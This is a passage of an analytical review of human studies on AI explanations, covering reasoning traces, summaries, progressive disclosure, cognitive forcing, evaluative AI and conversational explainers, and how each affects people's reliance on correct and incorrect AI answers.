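On average, people shown only the chatbot's answers solved 1.18 more problems than the chatbot did, while those shown full reasoning traces solved 0.46 more. The people shown full traces therefore corrected fewer of the chatbot's mistakes, rejected more of its right answers, or both. The published averages don't show which, so they don't establish that traces increased overreliance.

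The groups did not differ significantly in workload or in how usable they rated the system. Trust was higher with either kind of text than with answers alone, and people found the chatbot more interesting. So they liked the reasoning text, even though it did not help them solve more problems.

The session times are a poor measure of how long people spent reading. Fernandes and colleagues did not test the differences between groups, and the two groups with reasoning text had three extra questions and a comment box after every problem. People with summaries took longest, although they had less to read than people with full traces, so they must have spent some of the time on something other than reading.

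### What the full-trace result can show

The drop in performance may have causes other than the trace itself. GPT-5, the OpenAI model used in the other two conditions, provides only summaries of its reasoning, so the full-trace group used gpt-oss-20b, a smaller OpenAI model that shows its traces. The two models were equally accurate on the ten problems, which controls for the quality of their first answers, but the smaller model may have handled follow-up questions less well. The button is another difference, because anyone who didn't press it had to work out the answer from the trace.

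Fernandes and colleagues acknowledge both differences and suggest using a single model to compare full traces with summaries of those traces. The comparison between answers alone and summaries is easier to interpret because both groups used GPT-5. It supports the conclusion that summaries raise trust but have no clear effect on performance.

All three groups thought they had solved about eight problems. People with full traces had solved fewer than the other groups, so they overestimated their scores by the most (2.44 problems, compared with 1.74 for people shown answers alone).

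Fernandes and colleagues suggest that people took an enjoyable, fluent exchange as a sign that they were doing well. People who rated the chatbot as more interesting overestimated their scores more. But they gave these ratings at the end, so believing they had done well may have led them to rate the chatbot higher.

People's confidence in individual answers was also a poor guide to whether those answers were right. On a 0 to 100 scale, they were only 5 to 7 points more confident in right answers than in wrong ones, whichever display they saw. People who said they planned and monitored their own thinking more carefully tended to overestimate their scores more (r = 0.18), so a questionnaire about careful use of AI would be a bad way to find careful users.

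Participants' comments suggest how they used the text. With full traces, 35% relied mainly on the chatbot for answers, 31% used the trace to guide their own reasoning, and 21% worked out an answer before comparing it with the chatbot's. Another 10% found the trace a burden, and some asked the chatbot to shorten it. With summaries, 28% relied mainly on the chatbot's answers and 29% compared them with their own. These differences are modest and come from what people chose to write, but they fit the idea that long traces discourage some people from checking the chatbot's answers.

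Fernandes and colleagues found that the reasoning trace gave little benefit. This fits the cost-benefit account of why people skip explanations as Vasconcelos and colleagues set it out, since a trace that is about as hard to follow as the problem should give little benefit. Fernandes and colleagues instead see their results as a challenge to the account, because they take it to predict that effortful explanations reduce overreliance.

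### Telling right answers from wrong ones

Palod and colleagues measured separately how often participants accepted right and wrong answers. They asked people who had finished high school to judge a model's answers to eight maths, physics and chemistry problems from a demanding Indian engineering entrance exam. The participants knew enough to follow an explanation but usually not enough to solve the problem. Four of the eight answers were right, and participants earned $0.25 for each correct judgement.

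There were 25 people in each of five groups. One group saw a justification, and another saw arguments both for and against the answer.

| What people saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6.2 points |
| Full trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21.0 points |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15.0 points |
| Justification | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16.0 points |
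| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 points |

The paper concludes that reasoning traces and justifications make people more likely to accept answers whether or not they are right, and that only arguments for and against an answer help people tell right answers from wrong ones. Its figures do not support this conclusion for traces. People shown traces accepted many more right answers than people shown answers alone, but about the same share of wrong ones. Justifications raised acceptance of both, but more for right answers.

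People judged 60.4% of answers correctly when they saw reasoning traces, and the same share when they saw arguments for and against the answer, compared with 53.8% when they saw only the answer. They accepted wrong answers least often when they saw the arguments, but the experiment is too small to rank the formats because each group made only about 100 judgements of wrong answers. The rough 95% interval for acceptance of wrong answers with the arguments runs from 21 points lower to 7 points higher than with answers alone, and it would be wider if it accounted for each person making several judgements.

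If the rates in the table are roughly right, the best format depends on how often the model is wrong. If the model were right 90% of the time and acceptance rates stayed the same, people shown traces would judge 72% of answers correctly, compared with 66% for people shown arguments for and against. The arguments would do better if the model were usually wrong, or if accepting a wrong answer did much more harm than rejecting a right one.

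Two-sided arguments did not significantly improve decisions in the experiments by Bansal and colleagues. But their participants had to find the right answer themselves, while participants in the engineering-exam study only had to say whether the model's answer was right.

People were also poor judges of which texts helped them. They said justifications helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer in 83% of cases, compared with 57% for traces, although a different model wrote the justifications. People accepted 87% of answers when they found the trace helpful and 36% when they found it unhelpful, but they judged fewer answers correctly when they found it helpful (56%, compared with 67%).

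A confusing trace may therefore be a useful sign that the answer is wrong, though probably a weak one. Based on the published rates, about 56% of answers with an unhelpful trace were wrong, compared with 45% of those with a helpful one. Still, rewriting every trace into equally smooth prose could remove this sign.

### Traces that are good for training and hard to read

Developers also train smaller models on the traces that a large model produced while solving problems, so that the smaller models produce similar text. Bhambri and colleagues tested whether the traces that work best for this training are also easy for people to follow.

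The models and the participants worked on questions about the timing of events, with the relevant facts supplied. The user study split 100 people into four groups of 25, one for each kind of text: full DeepSeek R1 traces, summaries of those traces in under 100 words, after-the-fact explanations, and short steps that a rule-based program had generated and that were certain to be correct. Each person rated five examples on scales from 1 to 5. *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?* (Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2025), an earlier paper by the same team, gives the detailed ratings.

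| Rating | Full trace | Summary | Explanation | Rule-based steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Could follow each step without confusion | 3.46 | 4.54 | 4.28 | 4.84 |
| No major gaps in the reasoning | 3.33 | 4.54 | 4.26 | 4.72 |
| Mental demand | 4.65 | 2.87 | 2.92 | 2.31 |
| Frustration | 4.58 | 2.04 | 2.42 | 2.42 |

Training on full traces gave the most accurate answers for three of the four models tested, but people rated those traces the least interpretable and the most demanding. The rule-based steps were easiest for people to follow but among the worst for training. Bhambri and colleagues conclude that developers should design the text shown to users separately from the text used for training.

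The differences in mental demand seem to conflict with the law-school experiment, where full traces did not significantly increase workload. The tasks may explain this. People who rated traces had to read them closely, but people who solved logic problems could skim or ignore them, so even a long, tiring trace may have added little to their workload. Their workload scores also included the effort of solving the problems.

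The ratings also don't measure whether people understood the text. A person can follow every step of a summary without noticing that it leaves out the step where the model made a mistake.

### When the reasoning appears, and how certain it sounds

If readers find full reasoning tiring, a designer might delay it or hide it behind a button. Sun, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested both options in *Seeing the Reasoning*. The 68 participants judged a chatbot's answers to simple factual questions, such as whether Miami is on the American West Coast. The reasoning appeared immediately for 23 people, after a short delay for 22, and only on request for 23.

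The timing of the reasoning made no significant difference to trust, confidence or acceptance of the answers. People accepted 89% of answers with instant reasoning, 95% with delayed reasoning and 88% with reasoning on request. But the groups were so small that a comparison of two groups could reliably detect only differences of about 0.8 standard deviations or more. Many of the questions may also have been too easy for the reasoning to matter. The study had no group without reasoning text and did not measure workload.

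The content of the reasoning had clearer effects. Each person saw three correct pieces of reasoning and three with a deliberate mistake, such as placing Miami in California. People accepted 94% of answers with correct reasoning and 86% of those with a mistake. In the Miami example, the answer was right even when the reasoning was wrong, so rejecting it because of the mistake would have been an error. Several participants said that a mismatch between the answer and the reasoning made them trust the system less.

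A single sentence about certainty had at least as large an effect. People accepted 96% of answers when the reasoning ended with a statement that the model was sure, compared with 84% when it ended with a statement of hesitation. Sun and colleagues added these statements regardless of whether the reasoning was correct, so they gave people no information about its correctness. The persuasive explanations that Marusich and colleagues tested had a less consistent effect.

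### Six ways to lay out the same solution

Changing the structure of the reasoning might help more than changing when it appears. In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, Lim, Shin and Hong (2026) tested six formats on 50 people recruited in university classes. GPT-5 generated all of the text for arithmetic, factual and logic problems. The researchers kept only problems that the model solved correctly in every format, then inserted a single mistake into some of the solutions.

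Participants looked for a mistake in each solution and chose the step where it occurred. A false alarm means reporting a mistake in a correct solution.

| Format | Preferred overall | False alarms | Mistakes located | Ease of understanding (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 6% | 12.5% | 60.0% | 3.66 |
| Plain step-by-step reasoning | 22% | 7.7% | 95.5% | 4.12 |
| One of several attempts, with the level of agreement among them | 0% | 12.5% | 73.2% | 3.61 |
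| A plan, then its execution | 26% | 19.2% | 57.1% | 3.62 |
| A series of smaller problems | 22% | 20.8% | 90.5% | 3.28 |
| A general template, then its application | 14% | 17.4% | 52.2% | 3.08 |

Plain steps did best on every measure except overall preference. Lim and colleagues emphasize that people preferred a format that was worse for finding mistakes, but that format, the plan, received only 13 votes to the plain steps' 11. People also rated plain steps as the easiest to understand, so their impressions were only partly wrong.

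The false-alarm rates are also based on few cases. A rate of 7.7% matches 2 false alarms in 26 correct solutions, and 19.2% matches 5 in 26. The difference between plain steps and plans in locating mistakes is much larger and less likely to be due to chance. However, only the formats with smaller problems and templates included mistakes in factual questions, so comparing all six formats is not quite fair. The main results do not include comparisons of time or workload.

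False alarms are likely to become a bigger problem as reasoning gets longer. If a reader wrongly suspects each correct step with probability f, independently of the others, the chance of at least one false alarm in n steps is

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ.

If a reader wrongly flags 2% of correct steps, they will flag at least one step in 8% of correct four-step solutions and in 55% of correct 40-step solutions. The solutions in this study averaged about four steps. Real reasoning traces can be far longer, and they often contain mistakes that the model later corrects. A reader who stops at the first odd step will therefore reject many right answers.

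### Rewriting and redrawing the reasoning

In *Improving LLM Interpretability with User-Centric Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Schröppel (2026) had a language model write its solutions for readers from the start. Each step included its goal, assumptions and result, so that a person could check it without rereading earlier steps. Clicking on a step highlighted the earlier steps it depended on. If someone found a mistake in a step, they could comment on it, and the model would keep the earlier steps and rewrite the rest.

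The experiment compared this format with ordinary step-by-step text. The analysis covers 80 of the 122 people recruited and excludes those who failed attention checks or repeatedly copied text. Each person checked solutions to four maths word problems, two right and two wrong.

| Average result | Rewritten reasoning (37 people) | Ordinary reasoning (43) |
|---|---|---|
| Ease of use (1 to 7) | 6.09 | 5.69 |
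| Usefulness (1 to 7) | 5.83 | 5.43 |
| Solutions judged correctly | 62% | 68% |
| Mistakes that led to a correct new answer after feedback | 36% | 60% |

People found the new format significantly easier and more useful, but neither measure of performance improved. The rough 95% interval for the change in the share of solutions people judged correctly runs from a 17-point drop to a 5-point gain. The last row covers only people who recognised at least one of the mistakes, which was 13 people with the rewritten reasoning (about a third of that group) and 24 with the ordinary kind (over half).

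The model's output was about three times as long in the new format (1,089 tokens compared with 345), partly because of hidden formatting and partly because each step repeated its context. Schröppel suggests that the extra length may have cancelled out the benefit of clearer steps. He did not measure workload or report checking times, so the experiment can't show whether higher ratings for ease of use meant less effort.

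ReTrace, built by Felder and colleagues, leaves the original trace intact and adds a visual guide to it. A second language model divides the trace into phases, such as defining the problem and verifying the answer, and writes a short summary of each. Users see these as blocks or along a timeline, and can click through to the original text.

An example in the paper shows how repetitive a trace can be. A model is asked how much more money a girl needs to buy a $100 wallet. It gets the answer, $5, after a few lines, then recalculates it, rereads the question and solves the problem again with algebra. ReTrace groups all of this checking into one block that the reader can skip.

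Eighteen people used both visual displays and the plain text, with a different problem each time. Felder and colleagues report that both displays helped people understand the model's reasoning more accurately and with less perceived effort. They also set out to compare task times, but do not list a time saving among their main findings. The result is the most favourable for accuracy and workload together, but the study was small. Accuracy here means describing the model's strategy correctly, which someone could do well and still miss a wrong step.

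The displays also depend on the second model's summaries. If a summary uses the word "verified" where the first model only repeated its mistake, the reader has less reason to open the original text. A study of whether ReTrace helps people catch errors would need some misleading summaries as well as wrong answers.

### Linking claims to evidence

Another option is to give people something outside the model's reasoning to check it against. *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (2026) compares chatbot answers about data with citations for their claims, with the code behind them, and with neither. Citations and code both made accurate statements seem more accurate to readers. Citations lowered the perceived accuracy of incorrect statements more than code did.

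People believed the accurate statements more and the incorrect ones less, as one would want. They also rated their understanding of the system higher with either kind of support. Their overall ratings of the chatbot's reliability hardly changed, possibly because the two changes in belief offset each other. A study that measured only overall trust would have missed the benefit. These ratings do not measure how long people took to check the statements or how much effort it required.

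Links may help readers who follow them. They may also make other readers more cautious, as listed sources seemed to do in the experiment Warren and colleagues describe. But if people come to treat a link as proof, a wrong claim with an irrelevant link could be more convincing than one with no link.

A link from "the applicant missed a payment last year" to the bank's record would let the loan officer check that claim quickly, and could reveal that the missed payment was the bank's own error. It would not help with the claim that the payment "points to a risk of late repayment", which can't be checked against any single record. If each rationale had five linked claims and each claim took 10 seconds to open and read, checking all of them for 200 applications a day would take about 2 hours and 47 minutes.

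## Explanations shown in stages, on request or after a first judgement

Few loan officers could spend nearly three hours a day opening the records behind every written reason, but most could open them for the few applications that look odd. Designers can therefore change how much time and effort an explanation takes by controlling when it appears. Some hold back detail so that people don't have to read it, while others hold back the AI's answer so that people have to think before they see it.

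| Method | What the user does | What the system then shows | Cost it should reduce | Cost it adds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progressive disclosure | Reads a short explanation and asks for more if necessary | The next layer of detail | Reading time and overload | Extra clicks, and the risk of never opening the layer that matters |
| Cognitive forcing | Decides first, waits, or asks for help | The AI's answer and explanation | Mistakes from accepting wrong answers | Time and effort, often on every case |
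| Evaluative AI | Picks a possible answer to examine | Evidence for and against it, usually without a recommendation | Settling too early on the AI's answer | The work of comparing the evidence |

### Detail in layers

Progressive disclosure is much older than explainable AI. Springer and Whittaker trace it to the Xerox Star, an early office computer, and to early word processors, which hid advanced controls so that beginners would make fewer errors. The usability specialist Jakob Nielsen writes that, in software generally, it helps beginners learn faster and make fewer mistakes but requires an extra click from experts.

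Hiding a reason in a later layer is riskier than hiding an advanced control. People who need the control usually know what they want to do, so they can look for it. But a loan officer who reads "the income is low for a loan of this size" may not know that the next layer mentions a missed payment, or that the missed payment was the bank's own error.

Springer and Whittaker describe how layers could work in their E-meter. The user first sees only the overall mood rating and a button for asking how the system calculated it. The first press shows one sentence about positive and negative words, and the second shows the few words that contributed most. Further presses show the remaining words, then how the researchers collected the data or a summary of the model. For a tool that predicts a patient's risk of disease, they suggest starting with the score and a sentence, followed by the main factors,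 similar patients, and finally a way to change the patient's details and see how the risk changes.

The idea came partly from one student who had seen all the coloured words, then pointed at the button again and wanted "bullet points to tell me why it works the way it does". Springer and Whittaker did not test the full sequence.

Meske and colleagues recommend layered explanations for people who are tired or short of time, such as nursing staff on a busy shift. Staff they observed often read only the first sentence of a long text, and some said they would rather be guided than see everything at once. The researchers advise designers to make the first layer quick to scan and let users decide how much more to read. If many people stop at the first sentence, that sentence also has to include any strong reason to doubt the AI's answer.

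Layers save time only if people can usually stop early. Suppose, with invented figures, that a short explanation takes 3 seconds to read, the full one takes 20, and opening it takes 2. If a loan officer needs the full version for a share q of cases, the average time is

3 + q × (2 + 20) seconds.

The average is 7.4 seconds if the officer needs the full explanation for one case in five. Over 200 cases, layers would save 42 minutes compared with reading the full explanation every time. If the officer needs it for nine cases in ten, the average is 22.8 seconds, and showing everything at once would be quicker. The two designs take equally long when the officer needs it for 77% of cases. Layers save less time for officers who would have skipped most of the long explanation.

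### Summaries, details and steps

Anik and Bunt (2026), in *Designing Effective Training Dataset Explanations*, tested progressive disclosure with 32 people. Their explanations described an AI system's training data, such as what it contained and how it was collected, rather than the reasons for a single output. The explanations were either summaries or detailed versions, and appeared either all at once or in steps. Participants assessed the system's strengths and weaknesses. The researchers graded these assessments and measured workload with NASA-TLX.

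Detailed explanations increased workload, but they also raised perceived trust, fairness and understanding, and participants preferred them. Showing information in steps did not effectively reduce workload, though participants felt they learned more. In *Advancing Pitfall-Aware Explanation Design for Human-Centered AI*, a workshop paper about the same experiment, Anik and Bunt (2026) add that workload was only moderate even with the detailed explanations, at 3.5 on a 7-point scale. There may therefore have been little overload for the steps to reduce.

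Anik's project page, *How Much Detail Should a Training Data Explanation Include?*, reports that people who saw detailed explanations in steps wrote the best critiques, with a workload similar to that of people who saw summaries. It also reports that users preferred summaries. The published abstract and the workshop paper agree with each other and contradict the page on workload and preference, so they deserve more weight.

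The experiment was also too small to establish that steps help more with detailed explanations than with summaries. The project page says that each person saw one of four versions, which leaves about eight people per group. To test the claim, researchers have to compare two differences:

(workload with details at once − workload with details in steps) − (workload with summary at once − workload with summary in steps).

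With eight people per group, an experiment has an 80% chance of detecting this effect only if it is about two standard deviations, which would be very large. Detecting an effect of half a standard deviation would take about 500 people. The preference for detailed explanations also suggests that participants saw both kinds, which would make the design more complicated than the project page describes.

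Showing the information in steps may have saved little effort in this task, because people probably needed most of it to judge a whole system. Those who saw it in steps may therefore have read nearly as much as the others. Participants also made no consequential decisions and did not have to reopen the layers for hundreds of cases. Simply delaying text may also make little difference, as Sun and colleagues found that the timing of a chatbot's reasoning had no significant effect.

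The critiques were a weak test of understanding. Anik and Bunt found it hard to grade the critiques for accuracy because people drew different but defensible conclusions from the same information. Participants with detailed explanations read some parts and overlooked others, so their higher ratings of their own understanding may partly reflect overconfidence. Summaries sometimes left people uncertain, which may have been appropriate given how little they had read.

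### Making people think first

Doctors already use forms of cognitive forcing, such as checklists and pauses before a diagnosis. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, adapted the idea to AI advice in three designs:

- On demand: people saw the AI's suggestion and explanation only if they clicked a button.
- First decision: people decided alone, then saw the suggestion and explanation and could change their answer.
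- Wait: people saw a message that the AI was processing the image, and the suggestion and explanation appeared after 30 seconds.

Participants looked at photographs of meals. They had to remove the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and replace it with a low-carbohydrate one with a similar flavour, choosing each from a list of about ten. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient to remove on 75% of the plates. On the others it failed to recognise that ingredient and suggested removing a different one. The explanation listed the ingredients the AI had recognised, so a careful reader could notice that one was missing.

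The analysis covers 199 people, who each used two designs and answered 12 test questions with each. Other designs showed the suggestion and explanation immediately, or gave no AI help. No group saw the suggestion without an explanation, so the experiment tests the effect of the forcing step, not of the explanation.

| Average result | No AI | Immediate explanation | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
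| Removed the right ingredient, all plates | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Removed the right ingredient, AI wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Removed the AI's wrong ingredient | Not applicable | 64% | 48% |
| Both choices right, all plates | 17% | 35% | 33% |
| Both choices right, AI wrong | 18% | 3% | 9% |

When people chose which ingredient to remove, forcing reduced overreliance from 64% to 48%. For the whole decision, including the replacement, overreliance fell from 30% to 26%, which was not a significant change. Forcing did not improve overall performance, and when the AI was wrong, people still did much worse than those who had no AI.

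The averages show roughly why the overall result did not change. They imply that when the AI was right, people removed the right ingredient 72% of the time with immediate explanations and 67% with forcing. If the AI is right in a share p of cases, the effect of forcing on accuracy is then

19 × (1 − p) − 5 × p percentage points.

The AI in the study was right 75% of the time, which makes the overall gain 1 point. If people behaved the same way with other AIs, forcing would produce a gain of 4.6 points with an AI that was right 60% of the time and a loss of 2.6 points with one that was right 90% of the time. It would make no difference at about 79%. These figures are rough, particularly because the researchers did not separately test the 5-point loss on cases where the AI was right.

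### What people thought of it, and who benefited

Participants' ratings only partly support Buçinca and colleagues' conclusion that people liked the most effective designs least. Participants found forcing significantly more complex than immediate explanations (2.95 against 2.64 out of 5), but no more difficult (2.84 against 2.86). Average ratings were lower with forcing for trust (3.72 against 3.91) and for wanting to use the system often (3.62 against 3.78), but neither difference was significant.

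The conclusion relies more on correlations. When the AI was wrong, people who trusted and liked the system more performed worse, and people who found the task harder were better at identifying the right ingredient. But people who trust the system may follow its wrong advice whichever design they use. The forcing designs did not differ significantly from one another in performance or ratings. With fewer than 50 people per design, the experiment cannot show whether a button works as well as a 30-second wait.

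The team also divided participants by need for cognition, which is how much a person enjoys thinking hard. When the AI was wrong, forcing raised the share of fully correct decisions from 2% to 11% among people who scored high, but the rise from 3% to 6% among those who scored low was not significant. Buçinca and colleagues warn that forcing could widen the gap between people who already do well and those who do not.

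The evidence for a wider gap is weak, because the team tested each group separately and did not report whether one gained significantly more than the other. Both groups improved by similar amounts at choosing which ingredient to remove, from 8% to 29% and from 9% to 26%. Their ratings differed more clearly. People with a high need for cognition trusted the forcing designs less (3.56 against 3.89) and liked them less (3.44 against 3.75), while the other group's ratings did not change significantly. The people who benefit from these designs could therefore be the least likely to use them voluntarily.

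### First decisions and other prompts in diabetes care

People who decide before seeing an AI's answer can still give up a right answer. Chen, Luo and Sra (2025), in *Engaging with AI*, asked 108 people 20 questions each about planning meals for diabetes. Participants answered each question alone, then with the AI's answer, and then with one of six additions to the AI's answer.

Deciding first gave participants an answer to compare with the AI's, but when the AI was wrong, they still changed 46% of their right answers to wrong ones (94 of 203). When the AI was right, they corrected 42% of their wrong answers and abandoned 5% of their right ones. Their accuracy rose from 64.6% to 67.5%, still below the AI's 77.5%.

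The next table shows the results of each addition. Information load is the researchers' calculated score for how much each display gave people to process, not a measure of the effort people felt. Each design had 18 participants.

| Addition | Information load | Engagement | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's confidence, next to the user's own | 0.60 | Rose (p = 0.001) | Rose (p = 0.004) |
| Chart of the user's and AI's past performance | 0.60 | Rose (p = 0.009) | Unclear (p = 0.092) |
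| Request for the user's own confidence | 1.20 | Rose (p = 0.006) | No clear change |
| Written explanation | 1.52 | Rose (p = 0.049) | Contradictory reports |
| Visual explanation | 1.75 | No clear change | Contradictory reports |
| Questions from the AI to prompt reflection | 1.97 | Unclear (p = 0.058) | No clear change |

According to the paper's abstract, written explanations improved accuracy, but according to its results section, visual ones did. Confidence levels are the only addition for which the paper consistently reports better engagement and accuracy. They required little reading and could have shown people which answers to examine. The questions that required the most reflection did not clearly help.

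These comparisons do not show that one design was better than another, because a significant change in one small group and not in another can easily be due to chance. The additions also always came last, when participants were considering the same question for the third time, so some of the improvement could come from having longer to think.

### Evidence instead of a recommendation

Miller (2023), in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, proposes a larger change, called evaluative AI. The user chooses which possibility to examine and asks for evidence for and against it, or asks what favours one possibility over another. The system can rule out unlikely options or suggest new ones, but it does not necessarily recommend one. For example, *Visual Evaluative AI* (2024) presents a tool that uses an image to show evidence for and against different skin cancer diagnoses. A doctor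 could start with the diagnosis she suspects and then look at the alternatives.

One way to calculate the evidence is to compare how common a fact is when a hypothesis is true and when it is false:

weight of evidence = log(chance of the fact if the hypothesis is true ÷ chance if it is false).

Suppose, with invented figures, that 30% of borrowers who defaulted and 10% of those who repaid had missed an earlier payment. A missed payment then has a weight of log(0.3 ÷ 0.1) = 1.10 for the hypothesis that a borrower will default. If 20% of defaulters and 40% of repayers had held the same job for eight years, that fact has a weight of −0.69. If the two facts are independent, the total is 0.41, which multiplies the odds of default by 1.5.

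Default can still be unlikely when the total is positive. If 20% of all borrowers default, the two facts raise this applicant's chance of default only to 27%. An officer who saw only the evidence, and not how common defaults are, could easily refuse the loan for the wrong reason.

This example also suggests that evaluative AI adds less when there are only two possibilities. The weights for "will repay" are the same numbers with the signs reversed, so examining the second hypothesis gives the officer no new information. With three possible diagnoses, a symptom may support two of them and count against the third, and a doctor who looked only at the evidence for the first would not learn this.

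Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, tested the method with 302 people, who judged whether each of 12 houses had a low, medium or high price. One group saw the AI's recommendation and the evidence for it. Another saw the same evidence without the recommendation. The third could see the evidence for all three price levels, also without a recommendation.

| Average result | Recommendation and its evidence | Its evidence only | Evidence for every price |
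|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the AI when it was wrong | 74% | 54% | 53% |
| Disagreed with the AI when it was right | 18% | 41% | 24% |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.290 | 0.295 | 0.267 |
| Time | 17.9 min | 18.6 min | 18.1 min |

People shown evidence for every price agreed with far fewer wrong answers than people shown a recommendation, but they also rejected somewhat more right ones. Hiding the recommendation was enough to reduce agreement with wrong answers. The evidence for the alternatives mainly helped people reach the right answers again.

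The Brier score measures both accuracy and confidence by squaring the gap between how likely people thought their answer was to be right and whether it was. The improvement was significant but small. A person who always gave their chosen price a 50% likelihood would score 0.25, which is better than any group's score.

The test favoured methods that make people agree less with the AI, because the AI was wrong about half of the houses. If the AI had been right 90% of the time and people had behaved the same way, people shown a recommendation would have accepted right answers or rejected wrong ones in 77% of cases, compared with 73% for people shown evidence for every price. People who rejected a wrong price also still had to choose between two others.

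In a second experiment, 95 people explained their choices in writing. Those shown evidence for every price used it more than the other groups did, and some noticed when two prices had similar support. But everyone in that group chose a medium price for one house when the right answer was high. For that house, all the evidence favoured a medium price, and strong evidence counted against a high one.

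*An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (2024), however, found that evidence for and against did not improve decisions. Everyone who received evidence from an AI decided more slowly, although cognitive load did not change, and many participants engaged with the evidence only superficially. Le and colleagues found similar times across their groups, but the results do not necessarily conflict, because all of those groups had evidence to read. Adding evidence where there was none slows decisions, but replacing a recommendation with evidence may not.

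### When to save time and when to spend it

A button that shows more on request can save or add time, depending on what it hides. A loan officer who doesn't press it still sees the AI's answer and a short reason under progressive disclosure, but has to decide without either under forcing on demand.

Progressive disclosure suits work with many routine cases, where most people need little detail and the first layer can identify the exceptions. A fraud analyst could see a score and one unusual fact, and open the customer's history only if the fact looked suspicious. Layers work poorly when the important information is spread across all of them, as it may be when someone has to assess a whole system. They also help little when a mistake looks routine, because the user has no reason to open the next layer.

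Forcing makes more sense when mistakes are serious, the AI is wrong fairly often and people can do better alone on the cases it gets wrong. Otherwise it takes time without improving people's answers. A 30-second wait on each of 200 loan applications a day would add up to 100 minutes. Based on the rough figures from the meal experiment, each extra correct decision would take 11 minutes of waiting with an AI that was right 60% of the time, and 50 minutes with one that was right 75% of the time. With an AI that was right 90% of the time, the wait would make decisions worse.

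Asking people to decide first can slow them down less than making them wait, if they would form their own view anyway. The intensive-care doctors in the simulated ward chose a dose before they saw the AI's, and would have stopped most of the AI's unsafe doses. But Le and colleagues cite studies in which radiologists who decided first used AI advice less, even when the AI was more accurate. Evaluative AI also leaves the decision to people, so it suits a difficult diagnosis with several plausible answers better than a quick yes-or-no decision.

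A system could use forcing steps for some cases and layered explanations for others. Buçinca and colleagues suggest adding a forcing step only where it is likely to improve the decision, taking into account the AI's uncertainty and the person's motivation to think. If a bank officer reviewed 200 applications a day, imposing a 30-second wait on only the 20 the AI was least certain about would add 10 minutes instead of 100, and the officer could read short, layered explanations for the rest.

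This would miss the cases where the AI is confident and wrong. Le and colleagues made these a quarter of their questions, so their study cannot show how common they are in practice. A bank could estimate their frequency by asking officers to decide a random sample of the confident cases before seeing the AI's answer, and having a second officer review any disagreements with the AI.

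## Explanations that users question, correct or help to choose

Human-in-the-loop designs let a loan officer influence what an explanation contains, whereas layers and waiting times affect only the timing of content the designer has already chosen. She can question the model, correct it, or work through test cases so that the designer can find out which explanation she uses fastest. This is extra work, so these designs are worthwhile only if they help more than an explanation that people just read.

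### Putting questions to the system

Officers and applicants need different explanations, and a system that answered questions could serve both. *MetaExplainer* (Chari, Seneviratne and colleagues, 2025) describes such a system for a model that predicts diabetes. A language model turns the user's question into a structured request that specifies the relevant patient details and the kind of explanation needed. The system then runs a suitable method, such as SHAP when the user asks why the model gave one output rather than another, and a language model describes the result in sentences.

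An error at any step can spoil the final text, which may be all the user sees. In a test with 53 questions, the program identified the right kind of explanation for 27. It recognised 11 of the 12 questions about the reasons behind a prediction, but only 1 of the 14 that called for similar cases, and none of the 5 about why the system gave one output rather than another. The abstract reports 70% faithfulness, but that figure is for the feature scores. The written answers scored only 25% on a measure of faithfulness to the results they described.

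One example in the paper involves a question about a 55-year-old man with a body mass index (BMI) of 18, whom the model supposedly predicts to have diabetes. The data cover only women, and the program found no matching patients, so it gave averages for a different group. It then listed the rules that a BMI of 32.25 or less leads to the output 0 and a BMI above 37.05 leads to the output 1. In this dataset, 0 means no diabetes, so the rule that fits the man supports the opposite of the prediction. A user who did not know the coding could easily miss this.

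Twenty students and researchers who worked with AI each rated 15 prepared pairs of questions and answers. More than 90% of the ratings for each kind of explanation were neutral or better, but only a third of respondents were neutral or better about their confidence in the system, or about using it for decisions. Of the respondents, 93% wanted to know more about what the AI had done, perhaps because the answers had made them curious or had left too much out. The percentages fit 15 respondents rather than 20.

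Nobody in this study asked their own questions or made a decision, and the study included no ordinary explanation for comparison. It therefore can't show whether asking questions helps.

### Ten loans with a chatbot

In *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?*, He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju (2025) asked 306 people recruited online to judge ten loan applications each. Participants first decided alone, then saw the AI's recommendation and could change their answer. The AI was right 70% of the time.

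One group of about 60 people saw only the recommendation. A second group could also open five kinds of explanation on a dashboard, including feature scores, the smallest change that would flip the output, and a form for trying out different details. Three other groups got the same explanations through a chatbot. In the simplest version, people chose from a fixed set of questions. The second version also commented on the three details each person had named as most important to their decision. In the third, people typed their own questions, and a system built on OpenAI's GPT-4 chose the explanations and wrote the replies.

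| Besides the recommendation | Session | Accuracy | Agreed with the AI | Switched to the AI's right answer | Kept their own right answer when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 22 min | 62% | 74% | 35% | 57% |
| Dashboard | 34 min | 65% | 86% | 50% | 29% |
| Chatbot, fixed questions | 52 min | 67% | 89% | 60% | 23% |
| Chatbot that took up the person's own reasons | 45 min | 64% | 85% | 52% | 26% |
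| Chatbot with a language model | 62 min | 63% | 89% | 48% | 11% |

Every group with explanations agreed with the AI more and gave up more of its own right answers. People who chatted with the language model kept only 11% of those answers, significantly fewer than people with the dashboard. Only the chatbot with fixed questions significantly increased switches to the AI's right answers. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups (p = 0.059), and all scored below the 70% they would have got by accepting every recommendation.

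The last column is based on few cases, because each person saw about three wrong recommendations and would have got some of those loans wrong anyway. The drop is still large, even though everyone had decided alone first. Deciding first evidently gives people little protection if they then spend several minutes exploring reasons for the AI's answer.

The paper's tests do not support its abstract's claim that conversation improved understanding. Ratings of understanding did not differ significantly between the dashboard and the two simpler chatbots. The researchers also compared the details that people thought important with those that most affected the output of the model being explained. The group with the language model did significantly worse on this measure than the other groups with explanations.

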